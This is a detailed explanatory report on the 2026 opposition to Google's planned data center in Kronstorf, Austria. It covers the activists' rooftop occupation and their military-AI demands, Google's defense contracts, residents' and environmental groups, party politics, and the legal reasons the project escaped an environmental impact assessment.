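As far as Eisler knew, the residents' group BIRK took no part in the occupation. He said his group supported BIRK's work and that, from what he had heard, BIRK's members "didn't think our action was stupid either".

The two groups also want different things. BIRK's petition calls for a transparent assessment of all the project's risks together. It had almost 58,000 signatures by early September, according to APA-OTS's *Demo gegen KI-Rechenzentrum in Kronstorf* (2026). A person could sign it and still accept the data center if the assessment turned out well, whereas the activists on the roof were not waiting for an assessment.

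### Why the activists chose a roof

Eisler said the main purpose of the occupation was to keep the media from losing interest. Newspapers and broadcasters had covered the protests heavily in previous weeks, but coverage had since declined even though local groups were still active. A banner and smoke on the roof of a Google building make a better picture than another meeting, and APA relied on such pictures in its report.

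Eisler did not expect the occupation itself to stop the data center. A few activists usually cannot prevent something big, he said, and he cited the climate group Letzte Generation ("Last Generation") as proof. Its members blocked roads in Germany and Austria from 2022, often by gluing themselves to the asphalt. The Austrian branch gave up in August 2024 because it no longer saw a prospect of success. Eisler thought that the summer of 2026 had proved the group's demands right, but that a movement needs far more people. As more join, he argued, each faces less repression and the political pressure grows.

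Sending 15 people onto a roof to show that 15 people are not enough makes sense if the occupation was meant as publicity for a larger movement. However, breaking rules can put off people who might otherwise sign a petition or come to a rally. The group limited that risk by not disrupting traffic. Occupying a building site on a Sunday inconveniences almost nobody outside the construction company, unlike Letzte Generation's protests, which had made commuters late for work.

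The group's name also recalls a more successful movement, the opposition to nuclear power, which has used the slogan "Atomkraft? Nein danke" ("Nuclear power? No thanks") since the 1970s. WOZ reports that the resistance to data centers reminds people in Austria of how the country kept nuclear power out. In a 1978 referendum, a narrow majority voted against starting up the finished nuclear plant at Zwentendorf, and it never opened. This is an encouraging precedent for people who want to stop a building already under construction, but it took a national vote, which supports Eisler's point about numbers.

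He believed that broad support was within reach because data centers don't benefit the general public and most people know it. That is too sweeping, since many of the people who honked at the gate probably use Search, YouTube or Maps, which the data center is meant to serve. A more careful claim would be that they could keep using these services if Google built somewhere else.

### Data centers the group would accept

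The written demand for a halt covers all planned data centers in Austria. In the interview, Eisler made an exception for data centers that Austrian-based companies need for computing and data traffic that must take place in the country. He said such centers had existed for decades and the group had nothing against them. It opposed the trend toward hyperscale and AI data centers, he said, putting their number worldwide at about 400 in 2018 and 1,300 at the end of 2025.

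By those figures, the number more than tripled in seven years. Eisler attributed the growth to AI and the cloud technology behind it, and said this boom was due primarily to war and surveillance. Armed forces and intelligence agencies buy such services, but he gave no figures showing that they account for most of the demand. Google has not said how much of the computing power in Kronstorf will be used for AI.

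The exception makes the group's position more reasonable, but it is hard to apply. Google has presented Kronstorf as part of a cloud region for Austrian customers, so a machine builder in Linz that stores its data there could claim to need the site. The same building might also train an AI model for users worldwide. A limit based on size would be easier to enforce than one based on purpose. An authority can read a data center's connection capacity from its grid contract, but the work its computers do can change from hour to hour. Depending on the threshold, a size limit could exempt the company data centers that Eisler wanted to protect and still stop a 500 MW campus.

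## The demand that no military or surveillance AI be trained in Austria

Two of the activists' four demands concern the purpose of the computing rather than its size. In a statement that Attac Österreich published, the activists argue that the data center will mostly train and run AI. They say that Google sells AI to the Pentagon and the Israeli government, and that Kronstorf will therefore help to improve mass surveillance and develop autonomous weapons. Google does have these contracts, but it also has data centers on several continents, so the contracts do not establish what the Kronstorf site will be used for.

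### How much of the computing will be AI

Training a model means adjusting billions of numbers until it gives good answers, which can take thousands of chips weeks or months. Running it means using the finished model, for example to answer a question or recommend a video. When Google announced the groundbreaking, it wrote of "extending its AI capabilities" but did not mention training.

Google will almost certainly run AI models in Kronstorf, because Search and YouTube already depend on them, but it is less certain to train them there. Werner Pamminger, the head of the province's business agency, praised nearby data centers for their short transmission times, which matter when a person is waiting for an answer but make little difference to training. However, a 500 MW campus would have enough capacity for both running and training models.

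The first hall's 25,647 square meters of computer space could hold roughly 8,500 to 10,000 racks, the cabinets that contain the machines, if each needs 2.5 to 3 square meters including the aisles. If cooling takes a tenth of the 150 MW, about 13 to 16 kilowatts remain for each rack. That is enough for ordinary servers, but racks with the latest AI chips can draw 100 kilowatts or more. About 1,350 racks drawing 100 kilowatts each would use all the remaining power and occupy less than a fifth of the floor. The activists' "mostly" could therefore be true of the electricity even if ordinary servers filled most of the hall. Their claim is a plausible guess, but Google has not confirmed it.

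### Google's return to military work

In 2018, employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon. Google then said it would not pursue follow-on work and published AI principles that ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. It dropped both exclusions in February 2025. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*, the revised principles still call for human oversight, testing and respect for international law and human rights. But Google also cited global competition and called for companies and governments to cooperate on AI for national security. Google therefore now decides case by case whether a weapons project is acceptable.

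The Pentagon signed contracts with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in July 2025, each worth up to 200 million dollars. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reported that more than 400 pages of contract documents became public after a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". Possible uses range from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting". Many passages are blacked out, so the documents show the purpose of the work more clearly than its details.

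The activists mention Pentagon contracts worth billions. The 2025 contract is far too small to support this claim, which is defensible only if it includes a December 2022 cloud contract that Google shares with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. That contract has a ceiling of 9 billion dollars. The four companies compete for individual orders under it, and none is guaranteed a fixed share.

Google's AI is nevertheless widely used at the Pentagon. Its Gemini model powered GenAI.mil, the military's AI portal, when it opened in December 2025 with 80,000 users. By June 2026 the portal had 1.5 million daily users, according to *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026). *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon announced the addition of ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on August 31, the day after the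 occupation in Kronstorf. Much of this use may be office work, and the user counts do not show how many people use the portal to plan operations or select targets.

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon named Google among eight companies whose AI it would use on classified networks. EconoTimes cites a report by The Information that Google's agreement with the Pentagon permits any lawful government purpose. The BBC reported that the agreement also limits domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, including target selection, and requires appropriate human oversight. The surveillance limit applies only within the United States, so it does not protect people in Austria or other countries.

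Some Google staff found these safeguards too weak. According to *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* (Collins, 2026), a director left in June over the Pentagon contracts. In October two researchers, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, left Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. Kirsch told the BBC that Google's oversight was not meaningful or sufficient for military and classified uses. Google replied that it checks public-sector contracts against its usage policies and AI principles, and that employees have ways to raise concerns. Outsiders cannot check how well these measures work in classified projects.

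### Project Nimbus

In 2021, Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a contract to supply the Israeli government with cloud computing and AI. The two companies' contract is worth 1.2 billion dollars in total, and its details were kept from the public, according to IsraelValley's *Project Nimbus* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Google CEO booed at Stanford commencement over Israel contract* reports that students walked out of a speech by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, at Stanford University in June 2026 because of the contract.

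Google has long said that Nimbus serves ordinary ministries and is not aimed at highly sensitive, classified or military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. This stated purpose does not guarantee how the customer will use the service. The Guardian reported in October 2025 that the contract forbids Google and Amazon from restricting which Israeli authorities, including the security services, use their products.

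Documents that the newspaper published in November 2026 show that the Israeli military transferred 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud to track Palestinians with face recognition, according to Perspektif's *İsrail'in Filistinlileri İzlemek İçin Amazon'un Bulut Sistemini Kullandığı Ortaya Çıktı* (2026). This is not evidence that Google did the same, but it makes the activists' worry about commercial clouds harder to dismiss.

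### Would any of this happen in Kronstorf?

Cloud companies divide their data centers into regions, and business customers usually choose the region where they store data and rent machines. Google decides where to run its own services. Its software assigns tasks to sites based on distance to users, free capacity, cost and the type of chip each task needs. It can move some tasks within minutes, but a large training run stays where its chips are.

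The rules for the customers the activists named make Kronstorf an unlikely location for their work. American procurement rules generally require cloud providers to keep Pentagon data in the United States or on military premises unless a contracting officer approves another location. Google also sells equipment that has no connection to the public internet, and EconoTimes reports that the Pentagon authorized it for secret data in May 2025. Nimbus required data centers in Israel, and Google opened a cloud region there in 2022.

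Still, such rules do not cover everything a customer might do. In August 2025 The Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit had used Microsoft data centers in the Netherlands and Ireland for mass surveillance, storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls there. People living nearby could not have noticed. Microsoft at first said it had no information about the kind of data the unit stored. After an investigation, it cut off the unit's access to some of its services.

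People outside the Kronstorf site could not tell whether military or surveillance AI was being trained there. A regular pattern of peaks in the site's electricity use might reveal a large training run, but training a model to detect tumors can produce the same pattern as training one to recognize tanks. Many customers share the building and encrypt their data, so even a technician replacing a broken machine would normally not know what it had been computing.

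The association GGI, which campaigns for fundamental rights and freedom of information, was more cautious than the activists. In an October press release, APA-OTS's *Hyperscale-Rechenzentren* (2026), it wrote that military use in Kronstorf was neither known nor ruled out. It also warned that a data center with military users could become a target in a conflict. In principle this is correct, because the laws of war permit attacks on objects that make an effective contribution to military action. The risk depends on what the site does and whether its users are at war, so it is low for a data center that mainly serves maps and videos.

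The Austrian army and police may be more likely customers than the Pentagon. Google said in April that the data center would give Austrian businesses and "public institutions" better access to its technology. An Austrian police force or army office that had to keep data in the country would have a reason to choose Kronstorf. The activists' demand makes no exception for an Austrian cyberdefense unit, which many people who object to American drones might accept as a customer.

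General-purpose models provide a more direct link to the Pentagon. If Google trained a version of Gemini in Kronstorf, it could copy the finished model to a military network in Virginia. Austrian electricity would then have helped produce a tool for the American armed forces, even though no Pentagon data had entered Austria. But the same model would also help schoolchildren with their homework, so calling its training "military" would use the word much more broadly than usual.

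The activists' moral objection does not depend on what the Kronstorf data center is used for. They reject AI for surveillance and military purposes "whether in Kronstorf or at other locations". Someone who does not want Google to profit from military or surveillance contracts can oppose its data center even if the site is used only for YouTube.

### Is war driving the boom?

Eisler is roughly right that the number of hyperscale data centers grew from 400 in 2018 to 1,300 at the end of 2025. The market research firm Synergy Research Group counted 430 at the end of 2018 and 1,136 at the end of 2024. At the recent pace of growth, the total would have been close to 1,300 at the end of 2025.

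His explanation that war and surveillance are the main cause of the boom does not fit Google's revenue. The company earned about 43 billion dollars from its cloud business in 2024. A generous estimate of its income from such work in a single year would include the entire 200 million dollars from the 2025 Pentagon contract, 86 million from Nimbus (half the total, spread over seven years), and 450 million from the Pentagon's cloud contract (a quarter of the ceiling, spread over five years). That adds up to about 740 million dollars, less than 2 percent of its cloud revenue. Unpublished contracts would have to be worth almost thirty times as much to bring the share to half.

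Civilian demand is much easier to find. The industry association Bitkom (2025) reports that the capacity of cloud installations in Germany grew by 16.5 percent in 2025 to 1,450 MW, almost half of the country's data center capacity. A paper by Fox, Privitera and Schnitzer on Germany's AI computing needs cites data showing that workers are adopting generative AI much faster than earlier generations adopted the computer or the internet. Neither source distinguishes military customers from civilian ones.

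Cheaper computing also creates demand. ÖAW-ITA (2025), the technology assessment institute of the Austrian Academy of Sciences, notes in a briefing for the Austrian parliament that in 2010 German data centers needed 1.82 units of electricity for every unit their computers used, and later only 1.52. Consumption rose anyway, because efficient operation encourages more use. Hanna Braun, a campaigner at Attac, argues in Amnesty International Österreich's *Kronstorf ist nur der Anfang* that companies keep building until there is too much computing power, because those with less of it risk losing market share. Her explanation doesn't depend on a war, and it fits the spending of the big cloud companies better than Eisler's does.

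The activists' demand is about military and state surveillance, and a ban on that would leave Google's advertising business untouched. Eisler's claim would be more defensible if "surveillance" included tracking internet users for advertising, which brings in most of Google's money.

### What the law could forbid

The EU's AI Act does not meet this demand. It exempts AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. It prohibits some civilian surveillance practices, such as building face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet. But it mainly regulates the sale and use of AI in the EU and largely exempts development before a system reaches the market. A company could therefore train a surveillance system in Austria for an overseas buyer without being subject to most of the act.

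The exemption leaves military AI to national governments, so Austria could pass its own law. The province could not pass one alone, because trade law and military affairs are federal matters. The district authority could not impose a ban through the trade permit either, because it examines dangers and nuisances such as noise, not the politics of a company's customers.

GGI wants the authorities to examine whether the data centers are compatible with Austria's neutrality. The constitutional law of 1955 forbids Austria to join military alliances or allow foreign military bases, but a commercial building with some military customers is hardly a base. Under the Hague Convention of 1907 on neutral states, a neutral country does not have to stop warring parties from using private telegraph or telephone lines, which suggests that Austria need not intervene. Any restrictions it does impose must apply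 to both sides. Applied to data centers, this rule would permit a general ban on computing for warring states, but a ban aimed only at Israel or the United States would be problematic.

Companies would probably challenge a ban as a violation of property rights, the freedom to conduct a business and the EU's free movement of services. The government would have to show that the ban served a legitimate aim and went no further than necessary. In 2004 the European Court of Justice upheld a German ban on a laser game that simulated killing, accepting human dignity as a reason even though other member states allowed such games. The government could cite that precedent to defend a narrow ban on training autonomous weapons. A ban on all military AI would be harder to justify, since it could also cover hospital software for the army.

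GGI invokes the EU's precautionary principle to argue that the builder must prove the project harmless. The treaty article GGI cites concerns environmental policy, so it is a much stronger basis for looking more closely at water or noise than for banning particular customers.

A disclosure law would be easier to defend than a ban. EU rules already require most data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing power to report their energy and water use, but not what they compute. Austria could require large operators to state each year how much of a site's computing goes to their own services, to training, and to defense and police customers. Google knows who rents its machines, so it could supply these figures without naming customers or revealing their data. Independent auditors would have to check the figures, and security agencies would demand exceptions. Training a general-purpose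 model would also count as civilian, even if the Pentagon started using the model a month later.

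## Residents, environmental groups and larger rallies in autumn 2026

Opposition to the data center began before the plans for the full campus leaked. In mid-June, Tips' *Kritik an Google-Projekt in Kronstorf wird laut* reported a rally at which speakers warned about electricity, water and soil while excavators worked on the site. WOZ writes that few Austrians had heard of Kronstorf before June. By September, the residents' group BIRK, which took no part in the occupation, could draw several hundred people to a protest in Linz.

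### What BIRK wants

BIRK brings together people from science, the arts, activism and the local population, according to *Google Rechenzentrum* (2026), a report in the regional newspaper MeinBezirk, so "residents' group" may describe only some of its members. On July 17, a week after Google confirmed the figure of 500 MW, BIRK held a rally at the building site. MeinBezirk counted about 200 participants, twice as many as Stadler, perhaps because the two reporters counted at different times. The marchers chanted that someone was stealing their soil and water, a variation on the climate movement's chant about a stolen future.

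The organizers said they had nothing against digitalization. They wanted politicians and companies to disclose their agreements. They also wanted full studies of noise, traffic and infrastructure, because they feared the data center could strain the power grid. They called for legal limits on the electricity and water use of large data centers, a requirement to use their waste heat, and binding protection for neighbors.

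The occupiers wanted the government to stop the building work, while BIRK was asking for information and conditions. The authorities could grant part of BIRK's request without a new law. Since September 2025, Austria's freedom of information act has given everyone the right to request information from public bodies, which normally have to answer within four weeks. If the municipality or the province has an agreement with Google, it must release the agreement unless a protected interest, such as a trade secret, outweighs the public's interest in seeing it. The act does not require Google to tell the occupiers what its customers compute.

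The demand for studies is complicated because the district authority already had several when it approved the first stage. BIRK objects that each authority examines only its own part of the project, and its petition calls for an end to separate permits. Traffic will probably be the weakest of its concerns once construction ends, since few people will work at the site.

A duty to use the waste heat would be hard to meet locally because Kronstorf has too few customers. It has perhaps 1,500 households. If each needs 15,000 kilowatt-hours of heat a year, together they need about 22.5 GWh, while the first stage at full load would give off close to 1,300 GWh, almost 60 times as much. Most of the heat would go unused unless someone paid for pipes to larger towns or to industry.

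### The march in Linz on September 11

BIRK called its next large rally for Friday, September 11, in Linz, the provincial capital. Tips' *Demonstration gegen Google-Rechenzentrum in Linz* listed the loss of soil and the high demand for energy and water as the reasons for the protest. The march was to start at 3 p.m. on Landhausplatz, outside the seat of the provincial government, and last about two hours.

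Euronews' *Hundreds protest Google data centre planned for small Austrian town* (2026), published on September 22, and a mid-October article in WOZ both reported a crowd of about 400. Both very probably refer to BIRK's march of September 11. The crowd size matches, and although WOZ gave no date, it described a march through the center of Linz, the same city as BIRK's. Euronews' phrase "rural Austria" refers to where Google is building, so it does not contradict this.

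WOZ described a mixed crowd that included Fridays for Future, the "Omas gegen Rechts" ("Grannies against the Right"), environmentalists and communists. The participants could hardly believe how many people had come. They called for "strict ecological and democratic rules" for building data centers, a demand much closer to BIRK's position than to the occupiers'.

Some of the banners went further. In *Von Kronstorf lernen*, Georg T. (2026) remembered the slogan "Google go home!" best. He writes for a Trotskyist group and calls the march impressive but gives no crowd size, so his account is more useful for the program. The program opened with a song by Bernhard Eder that parodies the Upper Austrian anthem and offers to swap the homeland for a "Googlehupf", a pun on the Gugelhupf cake. Christina Gruber spoke for BIRK, and two speakers from Guter Grund, a group concerned with soil, went through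 the planned water withdrawal in detail. The crowd walked from Landhausplatz to the main square and then across the Danube.

Dieter Wallentin, of the Steyr climate group Da Huat brennt, calculated that the data center would bring one or two jobs for every hectare of sealed soil. He assumed 50 to 100 jobs, so his result is correct only if Google seals all 50 hectares. The main building of the first stage covers about 3 hectares.

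Far more people signed the petition than marched in Linz. It received almost 58,000 signatures, more than 16 times the population of Kronstorf, so nearly all of them came from elsewhere. Fewer than 1% of the signatories could have joined the march.

### Environmental groups

GLOBAL 2000, one of Austria's best-known environmental organizations, announced on the day of the march that it would take part. The announcement appeared in APA-OTS's *Leopoldsdorf* (2026), a press release about another data center, for which the province of Lower Austria had just required an EIA. GLOBAL 2000 wants the federal EIA act to list data centers as a separate type of project. Gregor Schamschula, a lawyer at the environmental alliance ÖKOBÜRO, supports this and argues that EU law already requires an EIA. ÖKOBÜRO's *Studie zur Einführung von Schwellenwerten für Datencenter im Umweltverträglichkeitsprüfungsgesetz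 (UVP-G)* (2026) uses Kronstorf as its example of how much electricity an AI data center can consume.

These organizations want a procedure that could still end in a permit. Their case does not need exaggeration, but GLOBAL 2000 exaggerates in its press release. It warns that Google will seal an area the size of 70 football fields. Seventy full-size fields cover almost exactly 50 hectares, which is Google's entire site, including the land that will remain unbuilt. GLOBAL 2000 also repeats the comparison with all households in Upper Austria, which is realistic only for the full campus.

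GGI, the association that raised the question of Austrian neutrality, takes a position closer to the occupiers'. In October it called for an immediate halt to all hyperscale data centers and for no new permits until independent, public inquiries settle the open questions. Unlike the occupiers, it would let construction resume if the answers were satisfactory, and it would not halt smaller data centers. It also wants a new kind of examination, repeated regularly, for matters outside an EIA, such as a data center's purpose and who can access the data.

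GGI wrote in its press release, published by APA-OTS, that citizens cannot stop an approved project and that only lawmakers and the authorities that approved it can. However, a court can also overturn a permit if neighbors who raised objections in time appeal against it.

### The parties

The Greens are the only party in the federal parliament to have run their own campaign on Kronstorf. On the day of the July rally, their environment spokesman, Lukas Hammer, announced a motion to make an EIA compulsory, in APA-OTS's *Grüne/Hammer zu Google-Rechenzentrum Kronstorf* (2026). On November 18 they chose data centers as the topic of the National Council's opening debate that day, under a title warning against selling off Austria's water, energy and soil to American tech companies.

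The Greens' digital policy spokesman, Süleyman Zorba, called for stricter environmental impact assessment (EIA) requirements, an end to splitting projects into smaller ones, and a national master plan (APA-OTS's *Zorba/Grüne zu Rechenzentren* (2026)). A master plan would address the dozens of requests that grid operators have to deal with at once, whereas an EIA examines one project at a time.

The Greens are open to criticism on this issue because they ran the ministry responsible for the EIA act from January 2020 to March 2025. They amended the act in 2023 but did not add data centers, though few people were asking for that at the time.

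The federal government of the ÖVP, the SPÖ and the liberal NEOS has moved toward them. In September it was planning environmental assessments for very large data centers because of the dispute over Kronstorf, according to Glösel's *Umweltprüfung für Mega-Rechenzentren* (2026), published in an online magazine of the SPÖ's parliamentary group. The draft law from the ÖVP-led environment ministry sets the general threshold at 100 MW, according to MeinBezirk's *Debatte um UVP-Novelle* (2026). The Greens consider the draft too weak.

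In the November debate, Alexander Pröll of the ÖVP, the state secretary for digitalization, said Austria should build data centers that are "small, green, decentralized and sovereign" (APA-OTS's *Nationalrat* (2026)). Yet his party colleagues in Linz are promoting a 500 MW campus owned by an American company, which may be green but hardly fits the rest of that description.

In Upper Austria, the SPÖ conditionally supports the project, and the FPÖ could hardly campaign against it without attacking its coalition with the ÖVP.

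### Supporters and public opinion

Three days after the march, the project's supporters presented their case together. MeinBezirk's *Google-Rechenzentrum in Kronstorf* (2026) shows Achleitner beside the heads of the Upper Austrian Chamber of Commerce, Chamber of Labour and Federation of Industries. All four welcomed the investment. The Chamber of Labour's support matters most, because it represents employees by law and often disagrees with the other two organizations. Georg T.'s article claims to oppose the data centers in the interest of working people, whose official representatives in the province support the project.

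Achleitner argued that digital twins (computer models of real machines), simulations and intelligent robots need a lot of computing power and fast data processing. This is not a strong reason to build in Kronstorf, because most simulations could run just as well in a distant data center, and a robot that has to react within milliseconds usually needs its computer inside the factory. A data center in the region would mainly help with uses that need faster responses than a distant data center can give but don't need a computer on site.

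National opinion appears to favor data centers. Two weeks before the occupation, *Google baut in Kronstorf* (Pucker, 2026) presented a poll in which most Austrians wanted the country to actively attract them, though many worried about environmental risks, above all water use. The magazine *trend* summed this up as support for data centers, but not in one's own neighborhood.

The poll is compatible with BIRK's petition, because people who support data centers can still worry about water. It is less favorable to the occupiers, because a majority that wants to attract data centers would presumably reject a halt to all of them.

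### Other data centers that a national halt would stop

The best-documented of the other projects is in Leopoldsdorf in Lower Austria. *Pflicht einer Umweltverträglichkeitsprüfung für Rechenzentren im UVP-G 2000 verankern*, a motion by Krismer-Huber, Ecker and other Green members of the provincial parliament, describes plans by the American company CloudHQ to start building there in 2027 and rent out the capacity to large digital companies. The three planned buildings would be up to 300 meters long and have a total capacity of about 200 MW, including 70 MW in the first stage.

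CloudHQ's project in Leopoldsdorf would need almost nine hectares, or one hectare for every 22 MW. It would use less farmland per megawatt than Google's site in Kronstorf, which has one hectare for every 10 MW. But the nearest housing estate is only about 150 meters away, half the distance in Kronstorf.

Microsoft operates one data center in Schwechat, near Vienna's airport, and was building a second there in spring 2026, according to its information boards for residents (Microsoft, 2026). A halt to planned data centers might not cover a building already under construction, but the occupiers' demand to stop work in Kronstorf suggests that they would include it. According to GGI, about 40 people work at Microsoft's three sites around Vienna. Another large tech company is planning a project in Nickelsdorf in Burgenland, near the Hungarian border.

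Kronstorf and Leopoldsdorf alone would add up to 700 MW, more than the 500 MW of additional capacity that the industry's own association expects Austria to need. Some of the planned halls may therefore never be built, even without a ban.

### The comparison with Zwentendorf

Opponents of the data centers often recall the 1978 referendum on the Zwentendorf nuclear plant, which had a planned output of about 700 MW. Parliament had passed a law allowing the plant to start up and put that law to a referendum. On November 5, 50.5 percent of voters rejected the law, a margin of about 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million. Parliament banned nuclear power that December.

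Industry and the trade unions both backed the nuclear plant, just as the Federation of Industries and the Chamber of Labour now back Google. The plant's opponents were as mixed a group as the marchers in Linz. The plant would also have produced somewhat more power than the full campus would need.

The differences are larger, and the most important is the referendum. Austrian citizens cannot force a referendum. The National Council has to order it, and the vote has to be about a law parliament has passed, not an individual building permit. BIRK's petition is on a private platform and is not binding. Even an official popular initiative with 100,000 signatures would only oblige parliament to debate the matter. Opponents of data centers would first need a majority in parliament for a law, or at least for a vote on one.

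In 1978 a large opposition party, the ÖVP, also opposed starting up the plant. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky of the SPÖ had hinted that he might resign if he lost the referendum, which gave his opponents another reason to vote no. Today the ÖVP is the main supporter of the Kronstorf project, and only the Greens are campaigning on the issue.

Public utilities owned the nuclear plant, so the state mostly bore its own loss, whereas Google could demand compensation. A reactor accident could also have made large parts of the country uninhabitable, so voters in Vienna or Tyrol had reason to feel personally threatened, while a data center affects its neighbors most.

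Hainburg may be the better precedent for people who occupy building sites. In December 1984, thousands of opponents of a planned hydroelectric plant camped in a floodplain forest on the Danube and kept it from being cleared. The government called a pause, a court suspended the work in January, and the plant was never built. That occupation involved far more people than the one in Kronstorf and took place before construction had properly begun.

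### Santiago, Dublin and Abbots Langley

Disputes abroad have been decided by more ordinary means than a referendum. In Santiago de Chile, Google had an environmental permit for a $200 million data center. Residents objected to its water and energy use, and in February 2024 an environmental court partly reversed the permit because the authorities had not properly considered climate change and the city's groundwater. ABC News' *As data center industry booms, an English village becomes a battleground* reports that Google halted the project that September. The company said it would start a new application with air cooling, so the residents had changed the design but not permanently stopped the project.

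In June 2024, Google applied to add a third data center, of 72,400 square meters, to the two it already had at a business park in Dublin. South Dublin County Council refused permission. According to DatacenterDynamics, it cited the lack of grid capacity, the lack of significant renewable generation on the site, unclear power purchase agreements and the missing connection to a district heating network. Google replied that it could use an existing grid agreement, and appealed. At last report, in autumn 2024, the appeal was pending before the national planning board.

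The council's reasons closely resemble BIRK's demands, but the authorities in Kronstorf have much less freedom to act on them. An Austrian municipality has the most discretion when it zones land, and Kronstorf zoned these fields for business long ago. The mayor cannot now refuse a building permit on the grounds that Google's electricity contracts are unclear.

A national government can overturn a local victory against a data center, as happened in the English village of Abbots Langley. The council rejected a data center with a computing load of 96 MW on a field in the protected green belt around London. The developer, Greystoke, appealed, and Angela Rayner, then deputy prime minister, took over the decision. Her government wanted more data centers as part of its plans for growth, and she approved the project in May 2025.

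## Why the project needed no environmental impact assessment

No authority had to examine the environmental effects of the Kronstorf project as a whole before construction began. In Austria, a project needs an environmental impact assessment (EIA) only if the federal EIA act lists its type and it reaches the threshold for that type. The act does not list data centers.

### How the list works

The list is in Annex 1 of the act. Projects in its first column go through the full procedure and those in the second through a simplified one, and the third column sets lower thresholds for protected areas. The unit used for a threshold depends on the type of project. Gregor Schamschula, the ÖKOBÜRO lawyer, gave examples in GLOBAL 2000's *Rechenzentrum Kronstorf* (2026), including the megawatts of a power station, the spaces in a car park and the volume of water in a reservoir. No threshold depends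 on how much electricity a project uses. Nobody was building data centers of this size when parliament passed the act in 1993.

A data center can still need an EIA if part of it matches another project type. In unclear cases, the provincial government issues a screening decision. Applications for one can come from the developer, an authority involved in the permits, or the environmental ombudsman, a provincial official who represents environmental interests in such procedures.

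The provincial government conducts the EIA, and recognized environmental organizations, neighboring municipalities and citizens' groups with at least 200 signatures from the area can take part. According to a motion in the parliament of Lower Austria, without an EIA nobody assesses electricity, water, land, noise and waste heat together, and environmental organizations and neighboring municipalities have no legal standing in the separate procedures.

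Even without an environmental impact assessment, recognized environmental organizations could gain standing in the Kronstorf case by objecting in time. Austrian trade law gives them this right for "IPPC installations", industrial plants subject to EU emissions rules, and the district authority, the Bezirkshauptmannschaft Linz-Land, issued the trade permit for such an installation. The public could also inspect the application and its documents at the authority, according to its *Bekanntmachung nach § 77a Abs 7 Gewerbeordnung 1994*.

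### What Google's subsidiary applied for in 2020

In 2020, Volo zwei, the Google subsidiary that owns the land, asked the province of Upper Austria to confirm that its data center needed no environmental impact assessment. The province sent the application to the other parties on September 11 and decided in Volo zwei's favor on October 20.

According to the application, diesel generators would supply the planned campus with emergency power. Volo zwei did not specify how many, but expected that their total thermal input, the heat content of the fuel they burn per second, could exceed 200 MW once the site was complete. Wells beside the Enns would supply less than 6 million cubic meters of cooling water a year. The decision contains neither Google's name nor a figure for the data center's electricity use.

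The municipality had no objection in principle but wanted Volo zwei to follow guidelines it had drawn up with the ombudsman. The district authority complained that the number of generators was unclear. It recalled from an earlier meeting that Volo zwei was planning between 2 and 10 data centers on the site.

Only the ombudsman, Martin Donat, argued that the project needed an EIA. He accepted that emergency generators might not be a power station, since they do not run continuously. But he considered them "without doubt" a combustion plant of at least 200 MW, even if they ran only occasionally. He also found the application too vague and asked the province to have it improved or reject it. The province replied that it had all the figures it needed to check the thresholds.

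### Why the cooling water did not count

The province examined two types of project on the list. One was groundwater abstraction, which requires an EIA at 10 million cubic meters a year or more. Volo zwei's upper limit was 60 percent of that.

The threshold is only 5 million in certain water protection areas, and the data center could have exceeded it. The province checked its digital maps and found that the project affected none of these areas.

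Donat had also warned that cooling water returned to the Enns would noticeably warm the river, which is dammed at this point. The province left the issue to the later water permit, because the threshold depends only on how much water a project takes. Schamschula (2026), in *Einführung von Schwellenwerten für Datencenter im Umweltverträglichkeitsprüfungsgesetz (UVP-G)*, reports that, according to the federal EIA database, no project in Austria has ever reached the groundwater thresholds.

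### Why the generators did not count

The other type was "thermal power stations or other combustion plants" with a thermal input of at least 200 MW. Volo zwei had said that its generators could exceed this figure, so the outcome depended on whether they counted as a power station or combustion plant. The province decided that they did not.

The province took its definition of a thermal power station from a legal commentary that cites the Brockhaus encyclopedia. By that definition, the station first turns the energy in its fuel into heat. A heat engine, such as a gas or steam turbine, then turns the heat into motion, and a generator turns the motion into electricity. The province argued that a diesel engine skips the heat stage and produces motion directly. The engine does get hot, but nobody would use that heat.

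The province argued that a plant counts as a combustion plant only if its purpose is to produce heat for use as heat. Emergency generators are meant to produce electricity, and the province called their heat a "thermal waste product".

In September 2026 the environmental organization VIRUS criticized this reasoning in APA-OTS's *Rechenzentrum Kronsdorf* (2026). Wolfgang Rehm, VIRUS's EIA specialist, said the authority had failed to understand that turbines and piston engines are both heat engines. He is right about the physics. In a diesel engine, burning fuel heats the gas in the cylinder, which expands and pushes the piston. In a gas turbine, the expanding gas turns blades instead. If diesel engines did not count because they lack a separate heating step, gas turbines would not count either, although the province's definition lists them.

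The decision is easier to defend on other grounds. In everyday language, a power station supplies electricity regularly, and few people would use the term for a hospital's emergency generator. The grid operator estimates one failure in 306 years, with an average repair time of 3.21 hours, which works out at less than 40 seconds a year. A second grid connection, which fails about once in 23 years, can also take over. (The decision gives 18 years, which does not match its own failure rate.) The generators would therefore run almost only for tests. The commentary also supported the province's narrow reading of "combustion plant".

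However, the act sets its threshold by capacity and does not require a minimum number of operating hours, so a reserve power station that ran two days a year would still be a power station. Donat's reading therefore fits the text better, at least for generators that together could supply a city.

### From electric output to thermal input

A large diesel generator turns about 40 percent of the energy in its fuel into electricity. If generators had to supply the first stage's entire 150 MW, their thermal input would be about 375 MW (150 ÷ 0.4).

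| | Electric output | Thermal input at 40 percent efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the EIA act | 80 MW | 200 MW |
| First stage in Kronstorf | 150 MW | 375 MW |
| CloudHQ's project in Leopoldsdorf | 188 MW | 470 MW |
| Full campus in Kronstorf | 500 MW | 1,250 MW |

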